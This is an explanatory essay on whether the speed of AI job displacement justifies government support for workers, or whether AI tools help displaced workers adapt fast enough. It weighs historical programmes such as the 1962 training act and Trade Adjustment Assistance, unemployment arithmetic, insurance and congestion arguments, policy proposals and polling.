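# Does the speed of AI disruption justify government support for workers, or does AI help people adapt fast enough?

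## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many of the tasks that people do for pay, especially in offices, and employers who use them may need fewer people. Machines have taken over human work for centuries, and people have kept finding other work to do. The dispute is about how workers get from the old jobs to the new ones. Some people expect AI to remove jobs faster than displaced workers can find new ones, and they want governments to coordinate the transition and pay for part of it (the support claim). Others answer that the same AI tools make it easier to learn an occupation, find a vacancy or start a firm, so displaced workers will get back to work faster than they did in the past, without new public programmes (the adaptation claim).

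The two positions are not exact opposites. Someone can think that AI is a real help to job seekers and that a laid-off clerk still needs an income while she uses it. Someone else may doubt that AI helps job seekers at all but oppose public programmes because he thinks they waste money.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves how many jobs AI will eventually remove, how quickly it will remove them, and how quickly the people who held those jobs will move to new work. People often conflate these three questions in public debate.

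Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts prominent voices into three camps. The "alarmed" include Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The "patient", among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mostly dispute the timing, because they expect large effects spread over decades. The "excited", such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dispute the scale of the job losses, because they expect AI to create more work than it removes.

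None of this establishes how long a displaced bookkeeper will be out of work. Tawil lists the speed of job creation among the camps' disagreements. Displaced workers do need new jobs, but they also have to be able to take them. A payroll clerk in Ohio would probably have to retrain and move to fill an electrician's job in Texas, which is hard to do within a year.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, attacks the "lump of labor" fallacy in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. The fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. One of the firm's main examples is farming, which employed roughly a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent in 2017, without leaving a third of the country idle. This is a good argument about the final number of jobs but a much weaker one about speed, because the decline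 took most of a century, long enough for many farmers' children to choose other work. The firm expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. It is optimistic because it expects new demand and new firms, but it doesn't argue that AI will help people find or learn new jobs faster.

In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati uses a model to separate the questions. He fixes the share of work that AI eventually automates and varies only how fast firms adopt it. The same number of people lose their jobs on every path, but faster adoption means more of them lose their jobs at the same time.

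### Four terms

**Displacement** is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the worker to do it, rather than because of anything the worker did. A firm displaces a clerk if it lets her go when software takes over the invoices, but not if it fires her for theft.

This definition leaves out people who are never hired. Congress held hearings on automation in 1955 and 1960. *MDTA*, Kremen's history on the US Labor Department's site, records testimony by Walter Buckingham, a management professor, that the worker whom automation displaces is "the one who is not hired". A firm that stops recruiting graduates may do as much harm as one that lays people off, without adding anyone to the count of displaced workers.

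**AI exposure** is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. It measures potential change and does not predict job loss. A paralegal whose drafting is almost all exposed might lose her job, handle twice as many cases, or carry on much as before because her firm's clients want a person to do the work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, say that exposure may at best be necessary for displacement by AI, but not sufficient.

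Exposure to AI is also a poor guide to how much losing a job would hurt someone. Manning and Aguirre rated occupations on an index of their workers' savings, age, transferable skills and access to a dense local job market. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median on this index. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are in the bottom quarter of the index. The 37.1 million figure doesn't measure how many people will lose their jobs or how many would struggle afterwards.

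**Adjustment cost** is everything a displaced worker gives up in moving to new work, including time, pay, fees, and skills that employers no longer pay for.

**Cushioning** is government action that reduces what displaced workers lose or helps them into new work. The most familiar form is unemployment insurance, which pays temporary cash benefits to eligible people who have lost a job. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Training and job-search help also count. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) would go further and have an employment counsellor meet with each long-term unemployed worker to pick the most viable path, which might be retraining, money to move or help starting a business.

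Cushioning includes larger benefits and more retraining, but not slowing AI down or every policy that might get people back to work. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* lists benefits and retraining alongside looser job licensing, which is not cushioning because it removes an obstacle to work and costs the public budget little. Someone who believes AI helps people adapt fast enough could also support looser licensing.

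### What a displaced worker gives up

The claim that AI helps people adapt fast enough depends on which adjustment costs AI could reduce. It looks promising for some, but AI tools mostly supply information, and other adjustment costs have nothing to do with information.

| Part of the cost | What it consists of | Could AI tools plausibly lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Study and practice, course fees, transport and childcare during classes | Yes, for explanation and practice; less for work with the hands |
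| Search | Finding vacancies, writing applications, preparing for interviews | Yes |
| Living without pay | Rent, food and debts while no wage comes in | Only by shortening the time out |
| Credentials | Examinations, licence fees, required hours of supervised work | In part: examination practice, but not fees or required hours |
| Moving house | Deposits, removal, a partner's job, distance from family | Hardly |
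| Lost job-specific skill | Knowledge that earned money in the old job and earns none in the new one | Not the loss itself, though a tool might find jobs where more of the old skill counts |

Learning and job search are the steps AI could most plausibly speed up, but even there it would help only in part. Levy Yeyati lists the scarce inputs of retraining as instructors, training places, credentials, counselling, help with moving, and time. An AI tutor might do some of the work of instructors and counsellors, but a nursing school still has to find hospital wards where its students can train. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, points to everyday obstacles, such as transport and childcare, that lead people to avoid retraining or drop out of it. Studying at home with a chatbot avoids the travel, but parents still need childcare.

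In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, people with more savings can afford longer job searches. The economist Raj Chetty argues that this leaves them better off, because they don't have to take the first offer. A short time out of work is therefore not always a good sign, since it can mean either that an AI tool helped someone find the right job quickly or that they needed money too soon to keep looking.

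AI may be least able to help workers whose skills lose their value, because AI can be the cause. A machinist whose factory closes can often take her trade to another, but once software can do the work, her skill loses value everywhere at once.

Workers can avoid some of these difficulties by starting a business. A self-employed worker doesn't need a recruiter to choose her, but she still has to find customers and enough money to live on until they pay.

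### How much faster people would have to move

There is a simple piece of arithmetic that shows what the adaptation claim has to deliver. If ten people an hour enter a waiting room and each stays half an hour, the room holds about five people at any moment. Unemployment works the same way:

number of people out of work = number who lose jobs each year × average time out, in years

Suppose that AI displaces 1 percent of workers each year, on top of ordinary job losses, and that each of them is out of work for six months. At any time, 0.5 percent of the workforce would then be out of work because of AI. The occupations Manning and Aguirre studied cover about 145 million American workers, so AI would displace about 1.45 million of them a year and leave about 725,000 out of work on a given day.

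If the share of workers who lose their jobs each year triples to 3 percent, and they still take six months to find work, 1.5 percent of the workforce will be out of work at any given time, or more than two million people. To keep the figure at 0.5 percent, the average time out of work has to fall to two months.

If displacement speeds up that much, the adaptation claim requires AI to cut the time people spend out of work by two-thirds across everyone displaced, including those who are bad at using AI. A cut of one-third, to four months, would be an excellent result by the usual standards of labour policy, but the idle share would still double to 1 percent. Evidence that AI makes a cover letter quicker to write, or a course a fifth shorter, supports the adaptation claim but falls far short of showing that AI can cut time out of work by two-thirds.

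Tripling is a reasonable illustration. Levy Yeyati compares an adoption path that takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent complete with one that takes 4.4 years. Total displacement is the same on both, but the peak yearly flow is slightly more than three times as high on the faster path. Even on the slower path, that flow reaches 2.625 percent of the workforce. These are scenarios, not forecasts. If displacement does not accelerate, the claim that AI helps people adapt fast enough is much easier to defend, because no rise in displacement would offset the gain from shortening workers' time out of work.

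The arithmetic assumes a steady flow of layoffs, but after a sudden jump, the number of people out of work takes months to climb to its new level. It also treats the inflow and the time out of work as separate, although a rush of people competing for the same vacancies or training places could lengthen everybody's wait. The average can hide long spells without work. If nine people find work in one month and a tenth takes eleven, the average is two months. People who give up and retire early have to stay in the count, because leaving them out would make it look as if they had adapted. Time out of work also doesn't measure lost pay, so a displaced analyst who starts delivering parcels within a week would seem to have adapted quickly despite earning much less.

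### Earlier rounds of the argument

Economists were arguing over whether machinery could leave workers idle by the 1820s, when David Ricardo decided that it could. John Maynard Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Depression set in. He meant the unemployment that appears when people discover ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. His definition depends on the relative speed of these two processes, not the total number of jobs. Keynes blamed "the very rapidity of these changes" for the pain of his own time and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He did not say how long the temporary phase would last, which would have mattered to older workers.

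The worry came back in the United States in the 1950s under the name of automation. Unemployment rose from 3.9 percent of the workforce in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1960, by Kremen's account, and the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more rose from 7 to 11 percent. Twice in the decade, unemployment did not return to its old level after the economy recovered from a recession. Some economists thought more spending would fix this, while others thought the jobless had the wrong skills, in which case more spending would mainly raise prices. A few employers paid for retraining. General Electric's president said in 1955 that his company had already spent nearly $40 million on it.

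In March 1962 Congress passed the *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962*. The act lists automation first among the changes that had made many people's skills obsolete, and says that "Government leadership is necessary" to keep the benefits of automation from turning into widespread unemployment. The government would pay trainees an allowance for up to 52 weeks, generally no higher than the average unemployment benefit in their state. Most of the money was for unemployed heads of families or households who had worked for at least three years. Officials could choose someone for training only if they saw a reasonable prospect of a job in the new occupation.

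Jacobs puts the number retrained over the next decade at 1.9 million. The men typically trained as welders, mechanics and machine-shop workers, and the women trained for clerical work. Manning and Aguirre find that most of the workers who are now both highly exposed to AI and poorly equipped to adjust are in clerical jobs. The programme drifted from its purpose fairly soon. Mullin (2022) recounts in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* that, as unemployment fell below 4 percent, its managers turned from displaced workers to people who had never been ready for competitive employment. Congress replaced the programme in 1973.

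A second programme, for workers who lost their jobs to imports, began in the same year as the first. In his trade message of 25 January 1962, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for power to cut tariffs. He argued that people hurt by the cuts should not bear "the full brunt", and that the federal government should carry part of the burden, with more emphasis on "adjustment" than "assistance". That October, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance as part of the Trade Expansion Act. It offered workers 65 percent of their former weekly wage, or of the average manufacturing wage if that was lower, for up to 52 weeks. Workers could draw 26 more weeks to finish a course, or 13 more if they were 60 or older when they lost their jobs. The programme also offered counselling, training, job placement, and a relocation allowance for heads of families who had a job or a firm offer elsewhere.

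In 1962, lawmakers covered living costs, training, job search and moving, but paid nothing for the loss of skill itself. Evaluators have mostly found the results disappointing for displaced workers.

They also gave different reasons for the two programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* explains that the case for helping people hurt by trade, then and since, has been that the government owes something to those who lose by its own decision to open markets. Private firms, rather than the government, decided to automate. Congress instead justified the training act by the hardship and public cost of unemployment, and by the shortage of skilled people for the Cold War and "the space age".

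## The case for government support

Kennedy's argument for helping workers hurt by imports doesn't apply well to AI, so people who want public help for workers displaced by AI give four other reasons. They tend to use all four together, but the reasons support different programmes, and someone who accepts only one may favour quite a modest programme.

### No one sells insurance against the end of an occupation

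A bookkeeper can insure her house and her car, but she can't buy a policy that pays out if software does away with bookkeeping. Insurers can cover houses because they mostly burn down one at a time, but software can put everyone in an occupation out of work at once. Suppose a company charges 100,000 bookkeepers $500 a year each and promises $30,000 to anyone who loses her job to software. In an ordinary year 1 percent of them claim, so the company collects $50 million and pays out $30 million. If someone then releases a really good bookkeeping program and 20 percent claim at once, the company owes $600 million, or twelve years of premiums.

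An insurer could spread the risk of AI job loss by covering electricians and nurses as well as bookkeepers. But electricians and nurses have little reason to pay for cover they don't expect to need, and the most worried bookkeepers would be the first to sign up. A government can require everyone to join, and it can borrow to pay claims in a bad year. American unemployment insurance already works this way for job loss in general, though it replaces only part of a wage and usually lasts at most 26 weeks. That may be long enough to find another bookkeeping job, but it is short for someone who has to learn a new occupation.

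On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes insurance against the event that "automation suddenly takes most jobs". He suggests defining this as a fall in labour force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years. He thinks people could arrange some of this cover without insurance companies, because the risk is easy to measure and widely shared. But the insurance would pay nothing to a bookkeeper who loses her job while most other people keep theirs, and most proposals for government support are about people like her.

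Hanson also points out that people need to set up insurance well before the danger is apparent, which is awkward for supporters of a public scheme. If the scheme starts after bookkeepers know their jobs are at risk, it is partly a transfer to them from people in safer jobs, which may be a good thing to do but isn't really insurance.

The insurance argument justifies compulsory cover that workers or their employers pay into, including wage insurance, since workers would also want to insure against a fall in pay. It does not justify free courses or support for graduates who have never had a job to insure.

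### People without savings take the first job they can get

Suppose the bookkeeper has three weeks of savings. In the third week, a delivery company offers her $18 an hour. If she could wait until the thirteenth week, she would find an accounts job at $26, which pays about $16,000 a year more for full-time work. Supporting her for those ten extra weeks at $500 a week would cost $5,000. She could repay that from less than four months of the extra pay, but banks are reluctant to lend to people with no wage.

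Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, wants stronger unemployment insurance partly because, it says, the economy needs people to be able to search or retrain productively and find better-paid work. Donald Howard of the Irvine Foundation, which funds groups that help low-income workers in California, expects many displaced clerks to end up in worse jobs instead. On a conference panel that the Milken Institute published as *Abundance and Disruption* (2026), he predicted that some would end up delivering food for poor pay and no benefits. Howard thinks public discussion focuses too much on highly paid professionals. Clerical jobs have been a way up for people who finished high school but have no degree, and they are among the low-income jobs most exposed to AI.

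This is a good argument for paying people while they search for work, but only if they are short of money. Manning and Aguirre's index suggests that many highly exposed workers could afford to wait for a better offer. A loan might be enough for some of those who could not. The argument is also a poor fit for wage insurance, which pays workers only after they have taken a lower-paid job.

### One person's layoff slows down everyone else

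When an insurance company closes a claims office, it compares its savings with its severance bill. It has no reason to consider how the closure affects other people in town who were already looking for work. If forty suitable vacancies a month opened up within commuting distance, forty displaced clerks could all be back at work within a month, but four hundred would need ten months, even if they all searched just as hard. This is **congestion**, the slowing of everyone's progress when many people compete for the same vacancies, training places or recruiters' attention.

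The four hundred laid-off workers also stop eating out and put off replacing the car, so local businesses lose customers and may lay off staff too. Unemployment benefits limit this second round of job losses. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes the benefits as both a partial wage and an economic stabiliser, because they put money into the economy when work is hard to find. Economists have built formal models in which bunched layoffs do more harm than the same number spread out.

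If the problem is that too many laid-off workers are competing for the same jobs, the government should do more when many people are laid off at once: pay benefits for longer, open more training places and perhaps make employers give notice. It has much less reason to help one displaced analyst in a booming city. If four hundred clerks are competing for forty vacancies a month, coaching them all to write better applications may change who gets hired first, but it won't add vacancies. Courses that prepare some of them for other kinds of jobs would do more.

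### The winners can afford to pay

If a firm saves $60,000 a year by automating a job, and the worker who held it loses $20,000 a year in pay, the firm could make up her whole loss and still be $40,000 ahead, but nothing requires it to. Supporters therefore want the government to tax some of the gain and use it to help those who lost. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat writing in The American Prospect, wants a tax on AI to pay for new jobs as fast as AI eliminates old ones. The government would adjust the rate to keep AI from raising unemployment. His model is the charge on American telephone companies that subsidises phone service for poor households. That charge changes every quarter to raise what the programme needs.

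Many supporters also give a political reason. Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, told the White House that continued progress in AI depends on broad social support, so workers have to see that AI serves their interests. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, a commentary in Fortune, write that globalisation and the financial crisis hurt many families, and that the country's failure to help them reshaped its politics. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) makes a similar point about Trade Adjustment Assistance, which did not reach many of the workers it was meant to help.

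Fairness and public consent are different goals, and they could call for different payments. If the aim is to make up a loss, a cheque to the displaced worker is enough, and she can decide whether to spend it on a course. But then there is no obvious reason to exclude a translator who keeps her job at half the pay. If the aim is to maintain voters' support for AI, paying all of them a little might work better. Several politicians now favour an "AI dividend" of this kind. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026), who used to run economic policy in the White House, objects that paying everyone means accepting joblessness, and argues that the government should aim for full employment instead.

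The claim about consent is also a prediction about voters. Manning's main evidence for it is a January 2025 survey in which 32 percent of Americans were worried that their own job would eventually be automated, but people can worry about a technology without wanting to stop it.

### Why supporters don't want to wait for the statistics

Kornbluh and Rodney want the government to act now, but they concede that nobody knows how severe the disruption will be and that unemployment, at 4.3 percent in March 2026, was close to its pre-pandemic level. They therefore need to explain why the government shouldn't wait until job losses appear.

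Job losses from AI may not show up clearly even if they are happening. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) lists tariffs, oil prices and pandemic over-hiring among the other things that affect layoffs and hiring. Researchers' trackers count things like layoffs in AI-exposed occupations, but these counts are not direct evidence that AI caused the layoffs. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says that governments built their statistical systems for slower-moving economies. Manning has asked for more frequent surveys of firms and for quarterly figures on which occupations people move between.

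Equitable Growth reports that in 2026 claims for unemployment benefits did not rise along with known increases in unemployment. If that's right, claims are a poor early warning of rising unemployment, and the programme is also missing people it is supposed to help.

A government can't build a benefit system in a month. Howard recalls that the American safety net was brittle and open to large-scale fraud during the pandemic. Manning proposes that officials and economists agree in advance on what to measure and what to do in each scenario. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of the job losses is "no excuse" for not helping workers today.

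The case for acting early is strongest for general improvements to services for the unemployed. A better unemployment office helps people who lose their jobs for any reason, so the money would not be wasted if AI displaced very few workers. Programmes designed around AI carry more risk, because if they start before anyone knows who will lose their jobs, they may help the wrong people. Training under the US Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, for example, shifted away from displaced workers within a few years.

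### What supporters ask for

In *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from October 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calls for higher unemployment benefits that last longer, and for broader, more uniform eligibility rules. It also wants to change employers' incentives, because an American employer's unemployment tax generally goes up when its former workers claim benefits, which gives it a reason to contest their claims. The institute would also build better data systems to support people while they look for work, and shape the service around what workers need.

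The institute is wary of a separate unemployment programme for AI. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, which is hard when a firm cuts staff because of weak sales and new software in the same quarter. Congress would also have to keep renewing the programme, and it let the programme for workers displaced by trade lapse in 2022.

Other supporters argue for insurance specifically for workers displaced by AI. The economist Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* would give these workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. She designed this for a temporary rise in unemployment caused by AI. If unemployment becomes high and permanent, she thinks support should shift towards a guaranteed income, with less effort spent on getting people back to work. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) also proposes a new kind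 of insurance and sets out its details and costs.

The cost of any such plan depends mostly on how many people it covers. If AI displaced 1 percent of American workers a year, or about 1.45 million people, and each received $15,000, the payments would total roughly $22 billion a year. At 3 percent, they would total about $65 billion. A strict test of whether AI caused the layoff would lower the cost but exclude people who had lost just as much.

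Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes both federal wage insurance and a national minimum for unemployment benefits, which now vary a great deal between states. In a memo that The Hill reported, it said that with earlier technologies such as electricity "the biggest economic challenge is not permanent job loss" but disruption. Equitable Growth agrees with the Economic Policy Institute that unemployment insurance needs repair, but thinks repair won't be enough, because the programme ties benefits to past wages and was not designed to support people while they change occupations.

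The most unusual proposal, in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), would let workers choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or similar workers' group. The government would certify the groups. Each fund would pay benefits, match people with jobs and connect them with training. Employers and workers would pay for the system through payroll contributions, supplemented by federal subsidies, and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose a union fund. Unions in Denmark, Sweden and Belgium have long played a large part in running unemployment benefits.

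Hertel-Fernandez also openly hopes that workers who meet a union through its fund will go on to organise. American union membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce to about a tenth. He expects union funds to place people in better jobs, because unions know their members and care about pay. That is plausible, but a union also has a reason to steer people towards unionised employers, even if those employers have few vacancies. None of the four arguments for support is a reason for unions to run it, so the proposal needs a separate case for stronger unions.

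Payroll contributions are a problem for all insurance of this kind because every displaced worker stops paying in and starts drawing out. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that displacement could quickly erode the safety net's finances. Kornbluh and Rodney make a similar point about the federal budget, which relies more on taxes on work than on taxes on capital. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the government will have less money for transition programmes just when it needs more. This is a good reason to pay for support out of profits or general taxes, as Casar would.

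### Slowing automation is a different policy

Brookings' framework is the broadest of the proposals. It sorts policies into four groups and recommends using all of them.

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs, to buy time | An Illinois law against using AI in place of community college teachers; laws that require human judgement in sensitive decisions |
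| Steers | Influence which jobs people train for and how employers use AI | Recruiting people into nursing and the building trades; New York bills to tax firms that replace workers, or deny them subsidies |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Unemployment insurance; wage insurance; New Jersey bills for a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work, or who shares in the wealth from AI | A shorter working week; public wealth funds |

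Cushioning consists mostly of what Brookings calls buffers, plus those steers that help displaced workers find new jobs. A brake reduces the number of people who lose their jobs in a given year, but it does not help those who still lose them.

Brookings argues that brakes would slow the automation of jobs without discouraging the use of AI. The distinction holds for a college that gives its teachers AI tools but is not allowed to replace them. It is weaker for a call centre, where most of the saving may come from employing fewer people. If the law forbids cutting staff, the company has much less reason to buy AI software.

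Of the four arguments for support, only the one about congestion is a reason to slow AI adoption, because spreading layoffs out means fewer people compete for jobs at the same time. The arguments about insurance and savings are reasons to give workers money. The argument that the winners can pay is a reason not to slow adoption, since slower adoption leaves smaller gains to share. Casar, however, says that if his tax slows adoption, this is "a feature as much as a bug", because workers get more time to adapt. A tax that discourages automation would also raise less money, although fewer displaced workers would need support.

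Many people who want to cushion workers from AI disruption don't want to slow AI development. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, started a $500 million fund in 2026 to help workers through the transition, with Anthropic and Bank of America among its first partners. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she argues against both slowing AI development and a universal basic income. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large American union federation, took a similar view of new technology around 1950. Hertel-Fernandez quotes it as saying that it had never tried to halt technical progress. It wanted a say in how employers introduced new machines, and protection for people who lost their jobs.

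### What the polls found

In 2026, the Milken Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Harris surveyed 2,001 American adults and 502 executives at companies with revenue of at least $2 billion. Among the adults, 83 percent agreed that preparing the workforce for AI should transcend party politics, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats (Milken Institute, 2026). Among the executives, 88 percent said that the problem needed a coordinated national response and that companies could not solve it alone. Kornbluh and Rodney report that 80 percent of Americans want the government to start preparing transition programmes now.

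The pollsters also asked about specific policies, including wage insurance, advance notice of layoffs and free community college training. In The Next Big Think's *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026), two Harris researchers write that every policy had the support of at least 57 percent of workers and 82 percent of executives. Only 21 to 45 percent of executives, depending on the policy, said their own company was taking part. The researchers think executives are failing to act on their convictions. That probably explains part of the gap, but companies can't take part in a national wage insurance scheme when none exists.

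Workers were also more likely to support some of these policies in general than to say they would use them themselves. Two-thirds said they would enrol in a government retraining programme if they lost their job to AI, but only 34 percent would take a lower-paid job with wage insurance to cover the gap. Among Generation X workers, now roughly in their late forties and fifties, 57 percent said they would need a guaranteed income while they trained.

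These results show that a large majority wants the government to do something. Blue Rose Research (2026) similarly found that 79 percent of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI. But voters can agree that the issue should be above party politics without supporting a tax. Hertel-Fernandez reports a more demanding poll, in which at least half of voters supported Solidarity Insurance after being given the arguments for and against it. That is a respectable result for a plan to hand unemployment benefits to unions, but well short of 80 percent.

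## The case that people will adapt faster without new programmes

Most opponents of new programmes accept that some people will lose their jobs because of AI, but doubt that government help would get those people into new work sooner. In *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, a Wall Street Journal column, Gramm and Solon (2026) argue that past programmes slowed displaced workers down, and that AI could bring about "the most effective worker transition in history". Phil Gramm used to chair the Senate Banking Committee, and Michael Solon is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

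Opponents of new programmes draw on four claims, and often run several of them together:

1. AI tools make it cheaper and quicker to learn an occupation, find a job or start a firm.
2. AI makes production cheaper, which creates demand and new jobs.
3. Past government programmes failed and kept people out of work for longer.
4. Rules such as occupational licensing keep people out of new work, so governments should remove them.

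Only the argument about AI tools concerns whether AI helps people adapt faster. Even if job seekers had no access to chatbots, cheaper production could still create jobs, past programmes would have the same record, and barbers would still need licences. The argument about AI tools also doesn't depend on past programmes having failed, since AI could be an excellent tutor even if they had all succeeded.

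### AI as a help to the people it displaces

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues most plainly that AI tools help workers adapt. *AI at Work* (2025), its set of policy proposals, says that AI "can shorten the time it takes workers to acquire new skills" and make it easier to change careers. A tool that analyses transferable skills might show a warehouse supervisor a way into logistics management, or a shop worker a way into digital marketing. OpenAI also suggests preparing for professional exams with ChatGPT's study mode, which takes people through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer.

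The company also announced a jobs platform that would use AI to match employers with workers, and promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 (Simo, 2025, *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*). The certificates would show that a displaced clerk can use AI, but a logistics firm would also want to know whether she understands logistics.

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn, makes similar claims about job search and starting a business. In the Fast Company interview *Reid Hoffman says that AI can give you superpowers*, he suggests that someone whose job is at risk should ask, "how can the AI help me find a different job?" He also told young people that although first jobs are getting harder to find, "it has never been easier to create a first opportunity" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

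In *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*, a set of conference slides, the economist Rob Seamans (2026) cites a study of customer service staff in which AI raised productivity most for the least experienced. Someone who changes occupation is a beginner again, so a tool that helps beginners catch up "may help lower frictions" in the move. He lists similar studies of programming, writing, legal work and consulting. None of these studies followed displaced workers into a new occupation, and Seamans concludes that "we need more research".

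A college that wants to teach twice as many people has to hire instructors, whereas an AI tutor can take on the extra students the same day. Levy Yeyati notes that governments and firms can expand retraining, "but not instantly". AI tutors should also improve as AI does, so if better AI displaces people faster, those people will at least have better help.

But AI may not get better at helping workers adapt as quickly as it speeds up displacement. It may also be best at teaching the skills that are losing value, since a system that can teach bookkeeping well can probably do a lot of bookkeeping. It is more useful to a trainee electrician, because it can explain a circuit but can't pull cable through a wall.

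No prominent economist, company leader or official appears to have argued that AI will get displaced workers into new jobs fast enough to make new programmes unnecessary. Most people who say AI could speed up the transition also want someone to manage it. OpenAI asks for training grants and tax credits. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, warns that AI could put entry-level jobs out of reach faster than new jobs appear, "requiring a strong response from companies and governments". Hoffman says people handle the arrival of new technologies badly and have to steer it.

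Gramm and Solon come closest to making this case, but they want a large new government programme. Their national AI employment system would assess people's aptitudes, train them individually and track vacancies in real time, and it would include a work requirement. They say the government has not yet used AI to help the unemployed in this way.

The full claim therefore has to combine OpenAI's hopes for its tools with other people's reasons for doubting government.

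### New jobs from cheaper production

The strongest statement against any safety net is John Tamny's 2023 RealClearMarkets column, *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Require a 'Safety Net'*. He calls AI itself "the ultimate safety net" because, he argues, when firms can produce more with fewer people, capital becomes available for new ventures, and those ventures hire. He points out that capital has left Baltimore, Detroit and Flint for places like Austin and Palo Alto. But that example also shows a problem with his argument, because a worker laid off in Flint can't take a job in Austin without moving there.

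a16z has more detailed examples. As spreadsheets spread, the United States lost about one million bookkeeping jobs and gained about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as they did in 2000, yet the share of Americans in work is about the same after adjusting for age. The agents who remain have done well, with average weekly pay rising from 87 to 99 percent of the average for all workers.

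These figures are good evidence that the economy created other jobs, but they don't show what happened to the travel agents. If an agent retired at 58 and a graduate took a first job at a software company, the employment figures would look the same as if the agent had changed careers.

Cheaper production can also protect existing jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that lower costs may raise demand enough for an industry to employ more people, even though each worker produces more. For instance, if AI halves the cost of a simple will, many people who have never had one might go to a lawyer.

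New demand matters to the adaptation claim because job-search tools can't place people in jobs that don't exist. But expecting new demand doesn't tell us how long workers will wait for those jobs, and someone can expect it and still want public help. Democracy Journal, for example, accepts that automation lowers costs and raises real incomes, but calls for public policies to help workers adjust.

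### The complaint about past programmes

Gramm and Solon base much of their case on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has paid benefits to more than five million people. They cite government studies which found that the programme did not raise earnings and that displaced workers outside it found jobs sooner. They also cite a 1988 study by the economists Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, in which each extra week of unemployment benefits kept people out of work for up to one extra day. At that rate, 13 more weeks of benefits would keep people out of work for at most 13 more days. That delay matters, but it doesn't suggest that most people stop looking for work when they have benefits. Some of it may come from people waiting for a better job, and giving them time to do so is one reason for paying benefits.

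Gramm and Solon's larger fear is that support for displaced workers will turn into permanent welfare. They say labour-force participation among able-bodied people in the poorest fifth fell from 68 percent in 1967 to 36 percent as welfare spending grew. These figures cover a much wider group than displaced workers, and by themselves they can't show how much of the fall welfare caused.

Tamny raises a different objection, that nobody in government knows what to teach. He says anyone who could tell which industries will emerge from ChatGPT would be a billionaire. This is a reasonable objection to courses chosen by officials, but not to giving a displaced worker money for rent. It also applies to AI career advice, because a chatbot can't predict those industries either.

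Doubts about retraining extend beyond people who want less government. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who warns of a "messy middle" between today's disruption and any later abundance, calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention" in remarks quoted by the Miami Herald. However, *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports a study that found benefits for displaced workers, even in occupations at risk of automation.

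Even if every programme had failed, this would not show that people manage well without one, because displaced clerks could do badly with or without government help.

### Removing rules instead of adding programmes

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the damage from an economic shock depends on the rules in place when it arrives. In research it cites, American cities that had loosened their economic rules before the 2008 recession recovered jobs and incomes faster than cities with stricter rules. *New Technology, Same Anxieties*, a newsletter by a co-writer of R Street's piece, goes further and says that a place's recovery depends more on its institutions than on the size of the shock.

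R Street mainly criticises occupational licensing. The share of American workers who need a licence for their job rose from 5 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2020. Licences make it harder to change occupation and, because they are often valid in only one state, harder to move. R Street would rather have private bodies certify workers and compete for customers' trust. That seems fine for hairdressers, since a bad haircut does no lasting harm, but riskier for nurses.

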